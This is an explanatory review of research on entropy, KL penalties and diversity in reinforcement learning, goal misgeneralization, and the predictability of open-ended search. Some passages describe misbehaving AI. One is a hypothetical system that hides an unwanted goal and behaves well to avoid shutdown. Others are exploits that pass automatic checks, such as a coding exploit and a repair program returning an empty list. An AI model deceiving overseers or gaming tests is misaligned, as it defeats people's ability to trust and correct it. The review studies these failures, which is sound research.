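The formula describes training runs in which nobody tried to control entropy, so it doesn't show that keeping more entropy would have made the models better. A model becomes more certain as it learns to prefer right answers, so falling entropy may be partly a result of the model's improvement. Experiments that change the entropy are better evidence, and their results depend heavily on where in an answer the change occurs.

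The ordinary entropy bonus has worked poorly. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes it as not consistently effective in language models, and *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) says it brings no notable gains because the space of possible responses is so large. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, reports that a bonus applied equally to all tokens had no stable setting because some tokens lose variety much faster than others.

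*Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) helps explain this. It found that entropy is higher than average at words that direct the argument, such as "because" and "however", and in sentences where the model checks its work. An ordinary entropy bonus also adds uncertainty at all the other tokens, where there may be only one sensible continuation.

Other methods intervene more selectively. GRPO limits how much a single update can change a token's probability, commonly to 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 1% can then rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise all the way to 100%. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raised the upper limit to 28% and left the lower one unchanged. Entropy no longer collapsed, and answers became more diverse. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement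 Learning* (2025) proves, for the simplified case of random rewards, that the upper limit reduces entropy and the lower limit increases it. In maths training, adjusting the two limits was enough to prevent entropy collapse and improve pass@k.

Cui and colleagues instead identified the few tokens where the model was already confident and the reward made it more so. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two versions of their method. Clip-Cov ignores the update for these tokens, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them alone. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for an open-source training library, gives results for a 32-billion-parameter model. The model's average score across several benchmarks was 45.8 with GRPO, 47.2 with a raised upper limit, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths competition,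 KL-Cov raised the score from 21.8 to 36.8. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average gain was only 2.0 points.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a later and less favourable comparison, tested several of these methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found no ranking that held across both sizes and all measures. GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the larger model still solved 71.0% of the problems in a standard maths test. DAPO scored highest on that test with a single answer, at 77.2%, but KL-Cov had a higher pass@64 than DAPO, at 94.0% compared with 92.6%.

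In Clip-Cov's run on the larger model, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 updates as the answers grew to the maximum length and no longer included a final result in the required form. Total entropy is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will perform.

Cheng and colleagues used entropy to give tokens a larger learning signal where the model was uncertain, and capped the addition so that it could not turn a penalty into a reward. Unlike an ordinary entropy bonus, this doesn't push the policy towards uncertainty. When an uncertain choice succeeds, the model learns it faster and becomes more confident, and the extra signal fades. They report better pass@k, even with very large numbers of tries. More exploration in training can therefore improve capability while leaving the final policy less random where the model had been uncertain.

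### Stronger and weaker KL penalties

DAPO also dropped the KL penalty. The researchers argued that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning, so the penalty is unnecessary. A model trained with their full recipe scored 50 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 30 for their first GRPO run and 47 for an earlier DeepSeek model trained from the same base. According to Lu and colleagues, leaving out the penalty has since become common practice.

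The improvement from 30 to 50 is not evidence for dropping the KL penalty. DAPO reports the score after adding each of its other changes in turn, but no step isolates the effect of the penalty. The largest gain, 8 points, came from skipping questions the model always got right or always got wrong, since these provide no learning signal. Raising the upper limit on updates, the change aimed at diversity, added 2 points.

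Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) varied the KL penalty in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They trained a very small language model to find paths through a network of 100 points, where most pairs of points have several valid routes between them. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. Its diversity kept falling after that, until it gave only one path for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs then began to fall. With a penalty, the model kept many different paths, but its training accuracy stayed below 100%, and stronger penalties lowered it further.

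Wang and colleagues explain both effects by the same mechanism. If the starting model gives a valid step a low probability, the penalty keeps that probability from disappearing but also from growing much. They conclude that a KL penalty helps when the starting model is capable and hinders training when it is weak. This would account for some of the disagreement between studies, although their experiments use a much simpler model than the ones companies train.

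d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, looked for the same trade-off in ordinary language models. They built a benchmark of problems that have many right answers, such as colouring a map or planning with a limited set of ingredients, along with a program that identifies which right answer a model has given. Their diversity measure is the chance that two correct responses to the same problem use different solutions. Unlike pass@k, it doesn't rise merely because the model is right more often.

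Training reduced this measure in 14 of 15 comparisons on a model with 3 billion parameters. The model solved 73 of the 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after one type of training.

d'Aliberti and colleagues then varied the KL penalty on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Stronger penalties preserved more diversity but lowered pass@8 on average. They compared this with a method that stores one example of each right answer the model finds and keeps training on all of them equally. At the same level of diversity, the method with stored answers was more accurate on average. The KL penalty did better on the Python and ingredient problems, where the starting model already had a broad range of solutions. These results fit Wang and colleagues' account, since a penalty that pulls a model back to its starting point can preserve only the variety that was already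 there.

A fixed KL penalty may also stop preventing collapse as training continues. Huang and colleagues report that accuracy rose and then fell abruptly in two model families under several training methods, including GRPO with a KL penalty. They attribute this to the loss of alternative strategies. That may not be the whole explanation, because the Clip-Cov failure described above looked similar and involved answers that ran to the maximum length.

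Released models also give a narrow range of answers. On the three easier levels of their benchmark, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that seven leading models answered 99.1% of problems correctly, with a diversity score of 0.23. The most diverse small model they tested scored 0.57 but solved only 27.3% of its problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, gave an average of 1.16 different colourings when it solved each map-colouring problem eight times. In several domains, most of the known solutions remained unfound even after 512 tries. The cause is uncertain because outsiders don't know exactly how companies train these models. Different models settled on different answers, so combining responses from two of them covered more solutions than either gave alone.

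### Rewards for rare solutions

The entropy of a whole answer is the sum of the average entropies at its tokens. If a model picks evenly between two synonyms at twenty places in a solution, those choices add 20 × log 2, or about 13.9, to the entropy, while an even choice between algebra and geometry adds only 0.69. A policy can therefore get almost all of an entropy bonus by varying its wording.

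Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, respond by rewarding differences in strategy directly. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and a larger language model groups them by general approach. The method then divides each attempt's learning signal by its group's size raised to a power between 0 and 1. Suppose five attempts solve an equation with the quadratic formula, one solves it by factoring, and two others fail. In ordinary GRPO, each of the six correct attempts gets a signal of about 0.58. If the power is 1, each of the five common solutions gets 0.12 while the factoring solution keeps 0.58. The two strategies then get the same total signal, so the common one no longer benefits from being common.

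Hu and colleagues used a very weak KL penalty of 0.001 and summarized accuracy by averaging pass@k over a range of k. For a model with 7 billion parameters and up to 256 tries, ordinary GRPO lowered the average on AIME problems from 0.302 to 0.273, while training with the reward for rare strategies raised it to 0.335. On maths questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test, the reward only restored the starting model's average of 0.291. The gains over other methods designed to prevent collapse were smaller. With another model and up to 128 tries on the same exam, Hu and colleagues' method scored 0.264 and DAPO scored 0.258.

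Variety can also help when the task changes. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained models to find paths through graphs that had both short, easy routes and longer ones, then tested them on graphs where some of the routes were broken. Models that had learned only the easy routes did well at first but failed when routes were broken. Rewarding attempts that used different routes substantially increased the number of routes the model explored. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed a colour or an ingredient after training, the models trained on stored answers were more likely to produce another valid answer.

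Whether diversity itself makes models more accurate is less clear. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, training on stored answers raised pass@8 by 90% relative to the ordinary method and nearly doubled the effective number of solutions. But d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested a version that trained on common solutions more often than rare ones, and it was about as accurate overall despite preserving less diversity. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from training on past successes, which also involves extra training updates, rather than from giving rare solutions equal weight.

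Lu and colleagues increased variety in another way, by giving the model many different instructions for laying out its reasoning. They kept the raised upper limit on updates and used no KL penalty. A model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 48.7% on maths benchmarks with GRPO, 53.9% with DAPO and 56.2% with the varied instructions. Training also stayed stable for longer.

Rewards for rarity can favor exploits, as the coding assistant example shows. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the frequency of the outcome, which in the ideal case makes every outcome's probability proportional to its reward. On their grid, this method found all the good destinations, while GRPO found only one. For the coding assistant, it would give the ordinary repair 25%, the unusual repair 25% and the exploit 50%. Hu and colleagues' method counts any solution that passes the automatic check as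 correct, so an exploit that passes would also receive the extra weight meant for an original idea.

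## Do more varied behaviours mean more varied goals?

Varied behaviour is weak evidence of varied goals. Diversity methods usually compare behaviour during training, which may include no situation where different goals would lead to different behaviour. Goals can also differ considerably between training runs with almost no pressure towards diversity. Most of the experiments below measured what agents pursued in unfamiliar situations, so they are direct evidence about goals, though only in toy environments.

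### Behaviour and goals can vary separately

Many descriptors measure variety in how robots reach a goal, not in which goal they pursue. *Quality with Just Enough Diversity in Evolutionary Policy Search* (2024) gives the example of the percentage of time each of a robot's feet touches the ground. A search with that descriptor could produce robots that hop, limp and trot to the same place, and comparing their gaits wouldn't reveal where they were going.

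Different goals can also produce the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues imagine two very capable AI systems. One does its task as its designers intended, while the other pursues some unwanted goal but behaves well because it knows that people might otherwise shut it down. The two behave identically throughout training, so novelty search would treat them as duplicates. MAP-Elites would put them in the same cell and, because their scores were equal, keep whichever arrived first.

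Some descriptors do correspond to the goal. In *Quality Diversity for Robot Learning*, Batra and Nikolaidis (2024) note that many quality-diversity methods train a collection of agents, each of which moves to a different position. They show that one policy can replace the whole collection if it takes the destination as an input and works with a conventional route planner. The collection's variety does look like variety in goals, but it isn't very worrying, because an engineer can read each policy's destination from its cell. However, the cell records only where the policy finished in training, and the policy could have got there by following a fixed series of turns.

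A program can also attach a label to each behaviour. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, trained simulated robots without any task reward. At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill number, z, at random and gives it to the policy as an extra input, which stays the same until the episode ends. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state s that the robot reaches and estimates the probability q(z|s) that the robot is performing skill z. The policy's reward is

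log q(z|s) − log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that number in the first place. With 50 equally likely skills, a state that gives the discriminator no clue earns a reward of 0. One that lets it assign 90% to the right number earns about 3.8. An entropy bonus also rewards each skill for acting randomly. An erratic skill can stay recognizable only if it keeps well away from the states that other skills visit, so the two rewards together push the skills apart.

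A simulated half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. In two simple control problems, several skills solved the task in different ways. Eysenbach and colleagues report that changing the random seed had no noticeable effect on the skills, although the repeated runs they describe used only five seeds. A method can therefore produce a wide range of behaviours in one run, and that range can change little from run to run. The operator can also call up any of the behaviours by its number.

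But the number doesn't describe the behaviour, so someone has to run skill 17 to find out what it does. The result may hold only in the environment where it was run.

### Goals can differ between runs anyway

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. One used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still avoiding the hazards.

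This behaviour fits at least two goals, moving right and reaching the wall at the end. The training algorithm also used a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward would follow from each situation. Its estimates were highest at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Its actions fit the goal of moving right better, despite the critic's estimates.

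The agents behaved this way across several seeds, so CoinRun is an example of a surprising goal but not of varied goals. The same researchers found a similar pattern in a maze experiment. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, and agents trained with other seeds also preferred the gem. All these agents were trained with a small entropy bonus (a coefficient of 0.01), which put a little pressure on them to vary their actions.

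Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of chance much more thoroughly. They simplified the maze to a 5-by-5 grid with pure colours and no dead ends, which cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes. They trained over 1,000 agents in several batches. Agents within a batch differed only in their seed, which also determined their training mazes. They then put each agent in 1,000 new mazes with two objects and recorded which object it reached first.

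The researchers also measured competence, since a preference means little if the agent is just wandering. A trained agent took about 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for a random agent. Agents on their way to one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it.

Most agents trained to reach a yellow line strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the earlier experiment, but several equally competent agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went for the green line and others for the yellow gem, although they differed only in their random seeds.

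An agent's apparent preference for shape or colour comes partly from an arbitrary difference in how it learns to detect yellow. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both, and all of these work equally well in training. On a black background, an agent that relies on the green grid can see both a green line and a yellow gem, and it tends to choose the line. An agent that relies on the red grid can't see the green line, so it goes to the gem.

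This is only part of the explanation. An agent's choice between green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red grid shows the line. These agents split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers had expected them to generalize alike and couldn't explain the split.

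They then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Agent-439 was the only highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agent-2505 was highly capable and had no colour preference. Agent-2875 strongly preferred purple lines but did worse than a random agent when both lines were pure red, green or blue, which is a failure of capability rather than a different goal.

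Ramanauskas and Şimşek searched a large set of results for anything unusual, so they were bound to find some oddities, and they attribute one to statistical noise. But noise is unlikely to explain a strong preference measured over 1,000 mazes. If one run in 512 produces a particular unusual goal, a developer who trains once has about a 0.2% chance of getting it. A hospital that trained 200 robots independently would have about a 32% chance of getting at least one robot with that goal. Training more policies makes a rare goal more likely to appear in at least one of them, even when the training method doesn't push them to differ. The policies in a quality-diversity population may vary less in their goals than independent runs do, because they often share ancestors.

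Goals that vary between training runs can still be consistent within each agent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach one coloured shape, or first one and then another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and gave every object a score for how strongly that agent pursued it. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent chose more often in the remaining pairs about 90% of the time. The agents had fairly consistent preferences, although training had not required them to choose between objects in this way.

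Training history explained much of the pattern. Agents kept pursuing features of their first target after training switched to another. Brown and Young built a model with 57 parameters that predicts an agent's preferences from the objects it learned to reach. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two.

Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, whereas colour mattered more in the maze used by Langosco and colleagues. The networks and images differed, so a bias found in one toy environment may not appear in another. Brown and Young also used only one seed for each agent, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of an agent's preference came from chance.

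### Varied training situations can narrow the goals

A developer can vary the situations an agent trains in as well as the policies that training produces. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, agents became much more likely to go for the coin in new levels, and randomising a larger share helped more. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. Agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

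When the coin is in the middle of a level, an agent that seeks coins is rewarded and one that runs past gets nothing, so training favours seeking coins over reaching the end. Varying other features of the levels doesn't have this effect. The original CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 levels with different obstacles and layouts, but the coin was at the end of every one. The agents learned from that variety to get through unfamiliar levels, but it gave them no reason to prefer the coin to the end.

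Shah and colleagues found a less obvious case in a grid world with apples, shields and monsters. An agent gains 1 point for an apple and loses 1 for colliding with a monster. If it has a shield, the collision destroys the monster and the shield instead. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once they are gone. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them. In 200-step episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields when they could have collected apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes saw grids without monsters during training, and behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200-step episodes.

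Picking up a shield never earned points, even in the short episodes, so the rewards contained the information needed to learn the right goal. An agent could still learn the wrong one because it lost little by preferring shields while monsters were around. The experiment doesn't show how much goals vary between seeds, because Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each episode length and discarded the best and the worst.

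Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few informative situations may not be enough. Suppose total reward on a level runs from 0 to 1, and the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour in a share α of the training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If training only gets within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, the wrong goal can survive. In the hospital's mock-up, putting the lamp over the wrong door on one trip in a thousand would reduce a lamp-following robot's reward by at most 0.1%, so training that gets within 1% of the best policy might never remove the habit.

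Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on regret, the gap between the reward a policy gets on a level and the most that any policy could get there. A program called the adversary chooses training levels where the current policy's regret is highest. A lamp-following robot has low regret on average but a regret of up to 1 whenever the lamp is over the wrong door, so the adversary would keep giving it those trips. They prove that a policy within ε of the best possible against an ideal adversary is also within ε of the best reward on any mixture of the available levels, so it couldn't have a badly mistaken goal.

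They tested the idea in three kinds of maze, where the share of levels in which the goals require different behaviour ranged from 0.001% to 10%. With levels sampled at random, agents learned the right goal once these levels made up about 1% of training in one kind of maze and about 10% in the other two. Langosco and colleagues' 2% is therefore not a general threshold. In a maze where the cheese usually sat in the corner, random sampling failed at 1%, while every regret-based method succeeded.

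The regret-based methods sometimes failed too. In a task with keys and chests, one did worse than random sampling. This method used the highest reward the agent had achieved on a level as its estimate of the best possible reward there. The agent seldom did well on the informative levels by chance, so the method underestimated the agent's regret on them.

The training situations also have to vary in the right ways. Shah and colleagues stress that it is hard to anticipate every relevant difference before a system is used, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is still correct in the unusual cases. Variety in training can also broaden what an agent pursues. Brown and Young found that agents whose targets had included more distinct colours and shapes later pursued more kinds of object. In their experiment, the extra variety was in what training rewarded, so it broadened the agents'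 preferences instead of ruling some out.

Making the policies more varied doesn't by itself rule out any goals. If the lamp in the mock-up is always over the right door, training two hundred varied robots provides no more information about the intended goal than training one. But a policy's behaviour partly determines which situations it encounters. An entropy bonus could lead a robot into a rarely visited part of its environment where two goals require different actions, and the task reward would then favour the intended goal. In principle, more varied behaviour can therefore reduce the variety of goals, if such situations exist and the policy can reach them. Pure novelty search wouldn't have this benefit because it ignores the task reward.

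### Using diversity to reveal the alternatives

*Diversify and Disambiguate* aims its diversity pressure directly at the cases where possible solutions disagree. The method trains one network with several output heads, each of which gives its own answer. Suppose the labelled training images show cows on grass and camels on sand. Every head learns to label these correctly, which it can do by looking at either the animal or the background. The program also shows the heads unlabelled images from the new setting, including cows on sand, and penalizes each pair of heads for the mutual information between their answers. Mutual information measures how much one answer reveals about the other:

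I = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is how often one head answers a while the other answers b, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each head gives its answer overall. Suppose the new images include equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If both heads classify by the animal, they always agree, and their mutual information is log 2 (about 0.69). It would be the same if they always disagreed. If one head classifies by the animal and the other by the background, they agree on half the images and their mutual information is zero. The penalty therefore favours heads that use different features over heads that always contradict each other.

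The program then picks out the images on which the heads disagree most, and a person labels a few of them. The program keeps the head that does best on these. Most of the experiments used 16 labels, but in one a single label was enough.

In one test, the training photographs showed every waterbird against water and every landbird against land. On the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst, *Diversify and Disambiguate* scored 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two independently trained networks working together. Using labels to choose between the two networks raised their accuracy only to 36.0%, so neither can have learned to rely on the bird itself. Changing the seed produced different goals in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, where the red and green grids were about equally useful, but it may reveal much less when one feature is easier to learn than the others.

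These were classifiers, so the result concerns the features a model uses, not the goals an agent pursues. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried a similar approach on an agent in *CoinRun*. Their agent first trained with the coin always at the right-hand end, then explored 50 new levels without reward. An algorithm proposed two reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end, and a person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of new levels, compared with 59.1% for an ordinary agent and 55.5% for a simple program that always moved right.

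This evidence is encouraging but limited. The algorithm is proprietary, the test covers one game, and the improved agent, unlike the ordinary one, had extra training in the new levels. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of those levels.

With either method, nobody at the hospital has to think of lamps beforehand. An engineer could collect unlabelled pictures from the real wards and let the program find the ones on which its candidate goals disagree. The engineer could then see a lit lamp over the wrong door, provided the collection includes such a picture.

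### The missing experiment

No published study appears to vary only the pressure towards diversity and then measure which goals agents pursue in new situations. Brown and Young came close, but they kept the entropy coefficient at 0.01 throughout. *AutoQD* (2025) tested quality-diversity populations in simulations with altered masses and counted the policies that kept at least 70% or 90% of the best original reward. That count measures how well the policies adapted, but not which goals they pursued.

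Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small maze would be a good place to start. Researchers could train 100 agents at each of six strengths of entropy bonus, including zero, and keep everything else the same. At 40 minutes a run, this would take about 400 hours on a graphics processor, the same as ten runs in the original maze. They would then offer each agent the same pairs of objects in new mazes and compare how much preferences differed between equally competent agents at each strength. They should test each agent once with its usual random choices and once always taking its most probable action, because noisier steps under a large entropy bonus could look like a weaker preference. To study KL penalties, they would also need to start every agent from the same trained reference policy.

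For quality-diversity methods, the researchers would have to repeat the whole search many times, because policies from one search are related. They could compare each population with the same number of independently trained agents. They could also use one descriptor unrelated to the objects and another that records which object a policy approaches. They would need far more runs to detect rare goals, with about 1,500 independent runs under each condition for a 95% chance of seeing a goal that arises once in 500 runs.

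The experiment should also include two kinds of training maze. In the first, nothing would distinguish the possible goals. In the second, a worthless yellow gem would sit off the usual route, so only agents that explored would learn that gems earn no reward. If diversity pressure itself makes goals more varied, agents' preferences should vary more in the first kind of maze as the entropy bonus grows. If it mainly exposes agents to informative situations, more of them should learn to ignore gems in the second kind.

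Goals can become harder to predict without becoming more varied. For example, a larger entropy bonus might move nearly every agent from following colour to following shape, which would surprise a developer. The researchers should therefore write down a forecast for each condition before testing, perhaps using a model like Brown and Young's, and score it against what the agents do.

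## Are the products of open-ended search harder to predict and control?

The details of what an open-ended search produces are hard to predict, but its broad results are often repeatable, and people can sometimes reshape its products afterwards. An open-ended search keeps producing new things without a fixed end point, and each product can become the starting point for others. It overlaps with the diversity methods but doesn't always reward variety. In some systems, programs compete to copy themselves, and any variety is a by-product.

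The evidence below concerns behaviour and, in the biological studies, bodies and genes. None of it measures learned goals, so it bears on them only indirectly.

### The argument from indirect control

Ecoffet and colleagues start by distinguishing the ideal objective, the explicit incentives and the agent incentives, which can differ. The ideal objective is everything the experimenter wants, including things nobody writes down, such as not causing harm. The explicit incentives are the pressures the algorithm actually applies. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents themselves pursue, if they can learn.

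In the hospital, the ideal objective is that patients safely get the right medicine. Ordinary training rewards deliveries, which is an incomplete but recognizable version of that objective. An open-ended search might instead let robots compete for charging points and set obstacles for one another, in the hope that good couriers emerge. The rules for sharing charging points have no direct connection with medicine, and the robots may come to pursue something different from both, such as staying close to a charger. Ecoffet and colleagues give hunger as a human example. Hunger once helped people survive, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

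Their remaining premise is path dependence. Each product of the search changes the conditions for later ones, so a small early difference can have large effects. The designer is therefore more like the regulator of an economy than an engineer specifying a product. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that it may be intractable to predict how even subtle changes to the starting conditions will affect the outcome.

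Part of this argument also applies to ordinary training. The CoinRun agents had a fixed reward for reaching the coin, and they still learned to run to the end of the level. Open-ended search loosens the link between what the designer wants and what the algorithm rewards, and accidents can accumulate over a longer history.

Departures from the explicit incentives aren't always bad. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that people value love, justice and creativity partly because they departed from evolution's single incentive to survive and reproduce. An agent might similarly turn out better than the rules that produced it, but a designer can't count on that.

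They also describe evidence against their own worry. An open-ended search may have higher-level regularities that make its results predictable even when the details are not. In convergent evolution, for example, separate lineages arrive at similar adaptations. People have also turned wolves into friendly dogs, and breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the intended problem.

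The foxes show that control doesn't always require prediction. Breeders didn't need to know how evolution would produce foxes, because they could observe tameness directly and choose which animals reproduced. Nobody could control the toads this way after their release. Ecoffet and colleagues say that much of the existing evidence is inconclusive, and they make few confident recommendations.

### Running the search again

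Researchers can test predictability by repeating a search and comparing the results. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed this as a thought experiment in 1989. He doubted that anything like humans would evolve again if someone could replay "life's tape". Bundy (2021), in *Replaying Life's Virtual Tape*, writes that such an experiment has to separate the effects of adaptation through selection, chance through random variation, and history through inheritance.

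Taylor and Hallam (1998), in *Replaying the Tape*, ran a digital version in Cosmos, a platform where small self-copying programs compete for energy on a grid. They started 19 runs with the same ancestors and settings, changing only the random seed, and each run lasted 300,000 time steps. They tracked twelve measures, including population size and variety, program length, and the time a program took to copy itself.

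Five measures, such as population size and age at death, generally showed no trend and were very similar across runs. The other seven changed over time, and some runs differed significantly from others on these measures. But when Taylor and Hallam compared the changes from one sample point to the next, no run differed significantly from any other. They conclude that all the runs behaved in the same general way, and that small differences added up to different outcomes. The second comparison is weaker evidence than the first because, with ten sample points per run, it used only nine changes per run and could easily have missed a real difference.

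In three of the runs, the whole population moved to a higher rate of execution errors, with no visible effect on how well the programs copied themselves. Taylor and Hallam attribute this to random drift. A goal could drift in the same way if training doesn't distinguish it from its alternatives, because selection wouldn't prevent the change.

They recommend at least nine runs with different seeds to be confident of seeing a variety of results. Nine runs give a 96% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs in 30% of runs, but only a 9% chance of seeing one that occurs in 1%. Their rule is therefore useful for learning what is typical, but not for ruling out rare, dangerous outcomes.

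Wagenaar and Adami (2004), in *Influence of Chance, History, and Adaptation on Digital Evolution*, moved copies of adapted populations of digital organisms into new environments. The organisms adapted quickly, but their history still affected how well they did, especially when the new environment was similar to the old one. If trained agents behave in the same way, behaviors from earlier training are most likely to survive a small change in the task, when a developer may be least inclined to check for them.

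Biologists have run similar experiments with living populations, mostly microbes. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews many of them and finds that populations that start out identical and evolve in identical conditions often reach similar overall fitness, but differ more in their traits and more still in their genes. Populations that are similarly fit in the environment where they evolved also commonly differ more when researchers test them in other environments. This resembles goal misgeneralization, although the biologists measured performance, not what an agent pursues.

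Some outcomes are rare even after a very long time. In one experiment, only one of 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolved the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen, even after more than 65,000 generations. Replays of the experiment showed that this ability depended on particular earlier mutations. Someone who had watched only the other 11 would have had little reason to expect it.

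Blount and colleagues conclude that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives and becomes less repeatable as lineages' histories diverge. In WashU's *Replaying the tape of life*, Losos says that convergence and its absence are both common, so researchers now need to explain why it happens in some cases and not in others.

A digital experiment shows the same difference between results and mechanisms. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which programs could evolve to check whether two numbers were equal. The ability appeared in about half the populations, and the successful programs used from 17 to 43 instructions. An observer could have predicted whether a given population would evolve the ability with about the accuracy of a coin toss, and could hardly have predicted the mechanism.

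These results don't show whether learned goals are more like fitness, which is fairly repeatable, or mechanisms, which are not. That probably depends on whether the training situations distinguish between the possible goals.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose an experiment to measure path dependence more directly. Researchers would run a search for a fixed time, copy its entire state, and continue the copies with different random seeds. If the copies diverge, chance events after the copying matter. If the copies stay similar while separate searches differ, events before the copying had already determined the outcome.

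One study that Lehman and colleagues describe came close to this design. Digital organisms had evolved to release a substance that helped their neighbours, and the researchers then made producing it a greater disadvantage to the organism. Most populations soon stopped producing it. Some consistently continued when the researchers repeated this stage many times from the same starting population. In those populations, the genes for the substance often overlapped with genes the organisms needed to live, so a mutation that removed one would usually damage the other. Someone who knew a particular population's genes could therefore predict the result, although it looked like chance when comparing different populations.

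The hospital's engineers could apply this to the lamps by making 20 copies of the robot search at generation 1,000, continuing each with a different seed, and testing the resulting robots with a lamp over the wrong door. If all 20 copies produced robots that follow lamps, the habit probably became fixed before generation 1,000, and the engineers could look for its cause in those earlier generations. If only half did, they could repeat the test from a later generation to find when the outcome was settled.

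### Is diversity to blame for the surprises?

Digital evolution has long produced results that its designers didn't expect. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes about such results from 90 submissions by researchers in the field. Comparing what each search rewarded shows whether pressure for diversity caused these surprises.

In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk. He scored each creature on a fixed objective, its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, and did not reward novelty. Instead of walking, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and picked up speed by falling over. Some added a somersault to keep moving. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

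Another fixed objective caused the same kind of problem in GenProg, a program that repairs software by evolving changes to it. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's version always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because it contained no numbers out of order.

Diversity methods have produced surprises too. Researchers used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They disabled the gripper so it couldn't open or close, expecting that the arm could only push the box clumsily. MAP-Elites found a way to hit the box that forced the gripper open and left the box held firmly inside. The pressure for diversity probably contributed, because an arm that can hold the box can move it to many more places.

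However, a fixed objective led to a similar result. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target in the air, but a software bug had disabled its main motor. The search produced an arm that slowly turned its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, so that the momentum turned the whole robot. It repeated this movement until it reached the target.

MAP-Elites also produced a more welcome surprise. Researchers wanted a six-legged robot to have many ways of walking in case it was damaged, so they described each gait by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk without its feet ever touching the ground, but the search filled the grid cell for that case with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. A search for speed alone would not have kept this gait just for being different. But the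 grid also made the surprise easy to find, because the researchers knew which cell they had expected to stay empty.

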